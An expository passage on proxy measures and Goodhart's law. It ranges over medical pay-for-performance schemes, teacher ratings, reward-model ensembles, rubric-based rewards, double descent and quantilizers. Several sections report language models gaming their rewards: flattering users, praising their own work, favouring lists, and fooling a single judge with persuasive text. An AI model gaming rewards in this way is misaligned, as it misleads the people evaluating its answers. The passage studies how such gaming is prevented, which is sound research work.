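The closest to a direct comparison between more measures and fewer comes from Tower Hamlets in east London. Local health officials let practices leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one. The local scheme kept 33 of the 77 national indicators and aimed to encourage more holistic care. Of the 36 practices, 29 left. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that leaving led to a small but statistically significant drop in performance.

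The practices chose whether to leave, so those that left may already have differed from those that stayed. The comparison also used the national indicators, and we'd expect practices to slip on these once they were no longer paid for many of them. It suggests that dropping more than half the indicators did little harm by the old standard. We can't tell from it whether patients got the more holistic care that the change was meant to bring, because none of the indicators measured it.

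### Three ways to judge a teacher

Schools can combine test scores, classroom observations and pupil ratings, which seem much more independent than two entries in the same medical record. A teacher can drill pupils for a test, an observer may go easy on a colleague, and pupils may give high marks to a teacher who is merely entertaining, but there is no obvious reason for all three to happen together.

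The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, studied about 3,000 American teachers. It rated them by their pupils' gains on state tests, classroom observation and pupil surveys, and compared ways of weighting the three. Fairly even weights gave steadier ratings than relying mostly on test gains. These ratings also predicted pupils' results on more demanding tests slightly better, but predicted gains on the state test itself less well. This suggests that the three measures' errors were partly independent. But the ratings had no consequences for the teachers, so nobody had a reason to distort them.

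The same foundation then supported a scheme in which teachers' ratings were meant to inform decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. From 2009, three school districts and four groups of charter schools rated teachers on test gains and observation, and in some places on surveys. The scheme cost about $575 million over several years. In their final evaluation in 2018, RAND and the American Institutes for Research concluded that it had not achieved its goals for pupils' achievement or graduation. Few teachers had received low ratings.

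A likely reason is that observers become more lenient once the ratings matter. A head teacher who gives a low rating may have to defend it to the teacher, and perhaps find a replacement. This leniency raises almost everyone's score. The observations may still be independent of the test, but they no longer distinguish between teachers, so adding them to the rating achieves little.

The same thing happened beyond one foundation's project. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues compared American states that reformed teacher evaluation in different years, and found the reforms had almost no effect on pupils' results on average. Washington, D.C. seems to be an exception. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that teachers there whose ratings were just low enough to put their jobs at risk were more likely to leave, and that those who stayed improved their ratings. Unlike many other districts, Washington acted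 on its ratings. Higher ratings are only an improvement in the proxy, but later research found that pupils' test scores rose when teachers with low ratings left.

None of these studies compared a combined rating with a rating based on tests alone that carried the same consequences. A poor result could therefore mean that the extra measures were uninformative, or that they were informative but nobody used them.

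### Several reward models instead of one

Researchers can make that comparison directly in machine learning. Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold model used a single reward model as the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) replaced it with an *ensemble*, several reward models trained for the same task, and tested three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty when the models disagreed.

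Taking the lowest score works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a one-in-ten chance of overrating a strange answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is one in 100,000. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still one in ten.

With best-of-n selection, the two cautious rules removed the decline over the range tested, up to the best of 12,500 answers, though a decline could still begin beyond that. With plain averaging, the gold score still fell when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but removing it completely also required a small penalty on KL divergence. The results held for larger models and more data.

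Five reward models take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. To reduce this, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model with three small output layers, each producing its own score. Under ordinary training, the gold score rose and then fell as before. The model with three output layers did better, and about as well as three separate models.

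This result is slightly odd because three heads on one model share nearly everything they have learned. If they do as well as separate models, either a little independence is enough, or the separate models weren't very independent either.

*Helping or Herding?* (Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. Developers usually build a reward model in two stages, first training it on a lot of general text and then teaching it to score answers. Ensembles whose members differed from the first stage onward worked better than those whose members differed only in the second, as we'd expect if models that share less training make less similar errors. Both kinds worked better than a single model.

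Even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent every failure. For example, a language model trained with these ensembles drifts towards writing its answers as lists when people ask for help, because all the reward models have learned to overrate lists. Since they all make this error, disagreement between them can't reveal it. They learned from the same human preferences, so more models of the same kind would probably have shared the error. A gold model that also overrated lists would hide the problem, because an ensemble that matched it perfectly would count as a complete success.

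### Scoring answers against a long list of criteria

Nobody writes down the factors that a reward model counts. A more recent method is to list the factors explicitly in a *rubric*. For a medical question, the rubric might ask whether the answer tells the patient when to seek urgent help, mentions a dangerous drug interaction and avoids a diagnosis that the facts don't support. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If $c_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

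$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the criterion's weight.

Training language models with rubrics is very close to the proposal to add the factors that the measure left out. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, and those trained with rubrics did better on a medical benchmark than those trained on a judge's single overall mark.

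Adding criteria to a rubric may not help if every good answer already meets them. Junkai Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that over-optimisation comes mostly from errors in scoring the best answers, where the reward doesn't distinguish excellent answers from good ones. They had a language model compare pairs of strong answers, identify what made one better, and add that to the rubric. This made over-optimisation less severe, which fits the earlier theory about errors among the top scores.

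*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Zenan Huang and colleagues, describes a less subtle failure. Their model learned to open its answers with compliments to the user and to praise its own work. The researchers studied the failures and added a criterion against such tricks, which made training more stable. They could make this kind of revision, which Neth recommends, because anyone reading the answers could see the problem. They would not have added a criterion against a trick that fooled them too.

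A single judge often marks every criterion in a rubric, so the criteria may not work as separate measures. If the judge tends to believe confident writing, a confident answer can gain undeserved marks on all of them. Suppose an answer meets none of a rubric's 20 criteria, and the judge wrongly passes each one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the answer scores about 2 out of 20 on average and has almost no chance of scoring 10. But if one persuasive paragraph can fool the judge on every criterion at once, the answer may get full marks. Adding 20 more criteria would do little to prevent this, and a second judge with different weaknesses would probably help more.

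Each criterion also adds work. Somebody has to write it, or check what a language model has written, and the judge has to apply it to every answer from the model being trained, which can be hundreds of thousands of answers. Family doctors had similar extra work, but they did the recording themselves, in time they could have spent with patients.

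## Can a decline be passed by pushing further?

Pushing further gets past a decline only if the goal later recovers. Some declines end in recovery, but a rising proxy doesn't show which ones will.

A *valley* is a run of bad states between two good ones. A *temporary cost* is a loss caused by the change itself, such as time spent learning a new system, that fades as people adjust. If the decline comes from proxy failure, there is no guarantee of a recovery.

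In all three cases of this invented example, somebody raises a proxy in six steps. The table gives the value of the goal.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Temporary cost | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Proxy failure | 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

At step 3 the cases look the same, even to someone who can measure the goal. One test is to stop there and wait. If the loss is temporary because people are still learning, the goal should recover without any further push. In a valley or in proxy failure, it stays at about 8. Waiting can't distinguish a valley from proxy failure, because they differ only in what happens if the push continues.

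### Valleys between two good arrangements

A *local optimum* is a state that no small change improves, while the *global optimum* is the best possible state. They often differ when the parts of an organisation depend on one another, as in this imaginary factory.

| | Specialised workers | Versatile workers |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs, stored in a warehouse | 12 | 8 |
| Small batches, made to order | 7 | 15 |

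The factory starts with long runs and specialised workers, which is worth 12. Switching only to versatile workers lowers that value, because they cost more and long runs waste their versatility. Switching only to small batches also lowers it, because specialised workers sit idle between orders. A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore stay at 12. To reach 15, she has to make both changes at once or accept a lower value for a while.

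*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, by the business strategy researcher Daniel Levinthal, uses a model of this kind, borrowed from biology. An organisation has $N$ features, each with two settings, and the value of each feature depends on the settings of $K$ others. If $K$ is zero, the landscape has a single peak, and small improvements lead there from anywhere. Interactions between features make the landscape rugged, with several peaks, and the organisation's starting form then influences which one it finds.

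There can be many peaks. With ten features there are 1,024 possible arrangements, and each has ten neighbours that differ from it in one feature. If every feature depends on all the others, the values are effectively random, so each arrangement has a one in eleven chance of having a higher value than all its neighbours. That makes about 93 local peaks on average, and only one of them is the highest.

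So a valley is a good reason to search more widely, but not to make the same small improvements more intensely. Crossing one is also risky, because a firm halfway across looks worse than a rival that stayed on a mediocre peak, and its lenders may close it before it gets across.

In Levinthal's model, the height of the landscape is the organisation's performance itself. In the caseworker example, the goal also dipped as her employer added measures one by one, and the dip ended because the last measure completed the set. We can't infer from either case what happens when people climb a landscape whose height is only a proxy.

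### Costs that pass, and costs that only seem to exist

The best-known temporary decline in economics is the *productivity J-curve*, in which productivity dips after a major new technology arrives, then rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out the theory in a 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, arguing that technologies such as computers bring benefits only after firms retrain workers and redesign how they operate, and that national accounts mostly fail to count this work as investment.

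Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the production line. Output drops to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the redesign is valuable too, and the statistics omit it. When the new line raises output to 115, measured productivity jumps, because the statistics show the same workers and machines producing more.

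The original J-curve is therefore the reverse of proxy failure. The proxy, measured productivity, falls while the firm is doing something useful. For one type of investment, the error in measured growth is

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = (m-1)\,s\,(g_I - g_K).$$

Here $m$ is the value a firm gains for each dollar of recorded investment, $s$ is that investment's share of recorded output, and $g_I$ and $g_K$ are the growth rates of the investment and the capital stock. If $m$ is 10, $s$ is 2% and investment grows five percentage points faster than capital, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment later grows three points slower than capital, the figures overstate productivity growth by about 0.5 points a year. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate.

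To estimate $m$, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a second measure, the stock market. If investors pay far more for a firm than its recorded assets cost, the difference may reflect unrecorded assets. An earlier study had estimated the market value of a dollar of computer capital at about $12, with a standard error of $4, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues mostly assumed $10. Share prices are an imperfect audit measure because investors can be wrong for years and many managers' pay depends on share prices.

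The published version (2021) estimates that counting the intangible assets tied to computers and software puts US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. But the theory doesn't explain every disappointing figure. In the 2018 draft, the adjustment increases the post-2004 slowdown in annual productivity growth from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points, because hidden investment had been large before 2004 too. Research spending showed almost no J-curve, since it had grown steadily for decades. Software's dip began in the 1990s and still hadn't ended in 2017.

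Some firms do suffer real losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American factories that adopted AI, mainly for uses such as machine vision, before chatbots became common. A factory whose AI use was one standard deviation higher was 1.33% less productive, after allowing for its size, equipment, management and many other factors. Stocks of half-finished goods rose and workers lost their jobs, which suggests that the losses came from disruption on the factory floor and not just from bad accounting.

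Another comparison, between factories whose managers did and did not report a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, gave a loss of 44%. This estimate applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having that expertise. Firms that would have adopted AI anyway may have lost much less. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well.

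The recovery is harder to establish. Among younger factories, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But the growth figures cover only businesses that survived. If eight firms grow by 5% after a painful change and two shrink by 40% and close, the average change is −4% for all ten but +5% for the survivors. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They also couldn't locate the turning point because they didn't know when each factory had adopted AI. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the later draft describes its estimates more cautiously.

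A forecast of recovery isn't evidence of recovery either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years, yet on average they predicted a gain of 1.4% over the next three. These answers are about as consistent with an oversold technology as with the bottom of a J-curve.

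Brynjolfsson has since argued that American firms are beginning to see returns on their investment. He put US productivity growth at about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on data centres could have produced much of that growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He accepts that the figures are noisy and that confirming them will take several more quarters.

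### The valley of bad rationality

People on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, describe a similar dip in individuals. The forum defines the *valley of bad rationality* as the period when a person who has begun to learn rationality seems worse off than before. The definition does not assert that further learning will leave the person better off, only that someone "may then allege" this.

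Performance could dip when someone corrects only one of two errors that cancel each other out. Suppose a man should take on any project with at least a 50% chance of success. He is timid and insists on 70%, but he also overestimates every chance by 20 points, so he accepts the right projects. If he learns to estimate chances accurately, he turns down every project between 50% and 70%, and does worse until he also overcomes his timidity. He then accepts the right projects again, but does no better than he did at the start.

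In *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, Yudkowsky concedes that the theorems used to justify probability theory and decision theory apply to perfect reasoners, and that nobody has proved that each step towards perfection will help. He argues for carrying on because refusing one step also gives up every later step it would have made possible. He complains that critics consider a single step, or compare average believers with average atheists, when the fair comparison is with people who have gone much further.

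His evidence is mostly his own experience of working on confusing questions, where he thinks the benefits are obvious. He admits his knowledge of happiness and motivation is crude. He also quotes two readers. One had lost his religious faith and then his girlfriend, and was still miserable six months after she left. The other had been through something similar six years earlier and had recovered, with help from a sister who knew some cognitive behavioural therapy. Most people eventually recover from a break-up, whatever they have learned about reasoning, so these two cases are weak evidence about the valley.

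The people who write on such a forum are also the ones who stayed, since anyone who gave up because it made life worse has probably stopped posting. Yudkowsky says that nobody is guaranteed to end up higher than before.

### Double descent

Researchers can push past one decline in machine learning, at least by adding *parameters*, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Textbooks long taught that adding parameters first reduces a model's errors on new examples and then increases them through overfitting. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the error curve past the point where the model fits its training examples perfectly, and the errors fell again. They called this fall, rise and second fall in error *double descent*.

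Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues later found double descent in modern neural networks. Errors could fall, rise and fall again as the network grew or as training went on, and near the peak, adding training data could increase them. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that all these effects were strong when some of the training labels were wrong.

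In a small demonstration, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who coined the name "strong version of Goodhart's law", fits curves to the same ten points with models of three sizes. With 4 parameters, the curve can't reach every point but passes smoothly near them. With 10, it hits every point but swings wildly in between. With 10,000, it hits every point and is smooth.

When a model has ten parameters and must fit ten points, only one setting of the parameters fits exactly, and it usually gives an erratic curve. If the model has 10,000 parameters, infinitely many settings fit, and the usual training methods tend to pick one with small parameter values, which gives a smooth curve.

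For linear regression, later theory gives the average error exactly. Suppose we have $n$ observations and use $p$ independent, normally distributed features to predict an outcome. Let $S$ be the variance that those features could explain, and $R$ the variance due to noise and to features we left out. When many solutions fit perfectly, we take the one with the smallest coefficients. The average squared error on new cases is

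$$R\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) \quad\text{for } p \le n-2,$$

$$S\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)+R\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right) \quad\text{for } p \ge n+2.$$

Suppose $n = 20$, the noise variance is 1, and all the features together could explain a variance of 5. In one version, the first five features contain all the useful information, and in the other, it is spread equally across 40 features.

| Features used | Error, five useful features | Error, 40 useful features |
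|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 18 | 19.0 | 71.3 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Between 19 and 21 features the average error is infinite, and beyond that it falls in both versions. When all 40 features are useful, the largest model has the lowest error and is the only one in the table that beats using no features. When only five features are useful, the largest model is far better than the one with 18 features, but its error is still more than three times that of the model with five. Adding more useless features after the fortieth would slowly push the error back up towards 6. Double descent means that the error falls from its peak, but it can remain well above the lowest point on the curve.

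A penalty on large coefficients, a form of *regularisation*, removes the spike. An extremely heavy penalty sets every coefficient to zero, which gives an error of 6, so with the best penalty a model's average error can't exceed 6 at any size. Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma proved that for some regression problems, the error with the best penalty never rises as the model or the data grow. Their result about model size covers models built from random mixtures of features, so it doesn't apply when every feature after the fifth is useless.

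*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect double descent with standard practices such as early stopping, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. Developers may therefore have little need to push past the peak in test error.

*Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) describes some critics' argument that the second fall in error may appear because researchers plot two kinds of complexity on one axis. With decision trees, for example, a researcher might first make one tree bigger until it fits the data perfectly, and then average more and more trees. If errors fall during the averaging, the cause is a change of method, so the curve would give a manager a reason to change her present policy rather than persist with it.

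### Would more capacity rescue an institution?

Sohl-Dickstein extends the analogy to institutions. A weak organisation can't exploit its proxy very far. An organisation whose capacity roughly matches the task can do well on the proxy only by doing extreme things everywhere else. An extremely capable one might satisfy the proxy without sacrificing anything. One of his examples of building such capacity is basic research into clean energy, since cheap clean power would ease the conflict between growth and the climate. Another, which he calls dystopian, is abolishing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else.

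Making models bigger works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he thinks it would be a terrible idea to try to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals. He also doubts that this success is any reason to worry less about a very powerful AI with the wrong aims.

The warning follows from how overfitting differs from the other cases of proxy failure. In the curve-fitting example, the training data and the new data come from the same source, so one smooth curve can do well on both. The proxy also has a maximum, because no curve can do better than hit every training point. Once the model reaches that maximum, its score can't improve, so the preference for small parameters determines which of the curves that hit every point it ends up with.

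Neth's two-factor example has no such ceiling. With a budget of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, pursuing happiness alone left the goal at 4.25, with no beauty. A bigger budget raises that figure, but this approach needs a budget of 101 to reach 6.64, which a sensible division reaches with 20. The goal would reach 11.3 if we divided the budget of 101 sensibly.

Suppose we reward happiness only up to 4.25. Reaching that target still uses up a budget of 20, but a budget of 40 leaves enough for about 4.39 of beauty, which would bring the goal to 8.64. Whether people spend the remainder on beauty depends on what they care about when there is no reward. Extra capacity can therefore help an institution that can fully meet its targets and whose staff have good motives, but it does much less for one that rewards every further gain in the score.

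### Telling a valley from proxy failure

A wider search can find higher peaks, but it ranks them by the proxy. Suppose the factory manager judges arrangements by units shipped. She looks beyond her four familiar options and finds one that ships far more than any of them. It may be a better way to run a factory, or it may depend on skipping inspections. She can't tell which from the number of units shipped, because either would make it high.

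As in the earlier models of selection, whether searching further helps depends largely on the proxy's errors. It helps when the errors are normal and independent of the goal, but not when they follow a power law and the goal has an upper limit, even though the scores rise in both cases.

So we need an audit measure, and we need to read it past the point where the decline appears. In the opening table, the reading at step 3 is 8 in both a valley and proxy failure. The two differ at step 4, where the reading is 11 in a valley and 6 in proxy failure. An organisation can often get this later reading cheaply by trying the next step in one randomly chosen branch while the others stay where they are.

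The value of such a trial is easy to work out. Suppose we are at step 3 and can still return to step 1, where the goal was 12. If we must choose now, pressing on leads to 14 in a valley and 3 in proxy failure. It beats turning back only if

$$14q + 3(1-q) > 12,$$

where $q$ is the probability that we are in a valley. This requires $q$ to be above 82%. If we can instead take one more step, measure the goal and then turn back at a total cost of 1, the 3 becomes 11, and trying is worthwhile whenever $q$ is above 33%. An optimist and a sceptic who disagree about $q$ could therefore still agree on the trial.

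The calculation fails if the harm is irreversible. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, patients lost sight that no later policy could restore. It also fails if the audit measure becomes unreliable under the new conditions. A patient survey designed for ordinary clinics may miss problems in an unusual one, and people may start to game the survey as soon as the decision depends on it.

Someone who defends a decline as temporary should be able to say in advance which measure will recover, by how much and by when. Without a date, the claim is consistent with any result. For example, a factory might expect its stock of half-finished goods to return to normal within a year of installing a new system. If the stock is still high after a year, the defender can ask for more time but should be less confident.

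### Stopping short on purpose

If nobody can check what lies beyond the decline, we can limit how hard we optimise. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule does this when we can bound how far the proxy and the goal diverge. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* chooses at random among the better-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Taylor developed the idea at MIRI, an AI safety institute, whose *New paper* (2015) introduces it.

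A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* $\gamma$, which says how likely each action is under some ordinary way of choosing, such as what a person would do. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks from those at random, in proportion to $\gamma$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $c(a)$ is a hidden cost that is never negative, the average cost is therefore at most

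$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

Choosing from the top 10% of actions can do at most ten times as much harm, on average, as ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. Taylor shows that quantilizing achieves the highest average proxy score of any strategy that keeps harm within the same limit. The limit holds even if we don't know which actions are harmful.

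Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options. The proxy is accurate for 999 of them, and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other option has the highest proxy score but is worth −50.

| Rule | Average value for the goal |
|---|---|
| Choose any option at random | 4.9 |
| Choose from the top 50% | 7.4 |
| Choose from the top 10% | 8.9 |
| Choose from the top 1% | 4.0 |
| Take the top score | −50 |

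This quality-versus-effort curve also peaks in the middle. The best fraction is about 11%. If ten of the 1,000 options were traps, it would be about 35%, so choosing $q$ well requires some idea of how common traps are. The bound on hidden costs holds even with a poor choice of $q$.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes something similar for institutions. A highly competitive school could rank its applicants and then make offers partly by lottery, with better odds for those near the top. A slightly better application would then improve an applicant's chances only slightly, so applicants would have less reason to spend months polishing their applications.

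Taylor's method has serious limits, several of which MIRI acknowledges. It depends heavily on the base distribution: if ordinary behaviour already causes large hidden harm, a limit of ten times that harm gives little protection. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. Repeated choices raise a related problem, because the risk accumulates. In the example, a random choice hits the trap one time in 1,000, and a choice from the top 10% hits it one time in 100. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 10% for random choice and 63% for the quantilizer.

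An old objection to settling for "good enough" is that an AI system might achieve it by building a second system that maximises. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such actions are rare in the base distribution. That seems right, but it depends on someone supplying a distribution in which they really are rare.

Stopping short can also miss an excellent option that has the top score. If the trap is replaced with an option worth 200, taking the top score yields that full value, while choosing at random from the top 10% finds the option only one time in 100 and averages 11.4. The scores are the same in both situations, so a quantilizer chooses the same way in each. Quantilizing is sensible when we can't test the top option before committing to it, but if we can, even a small trial may be worth more than any choice of $q$.
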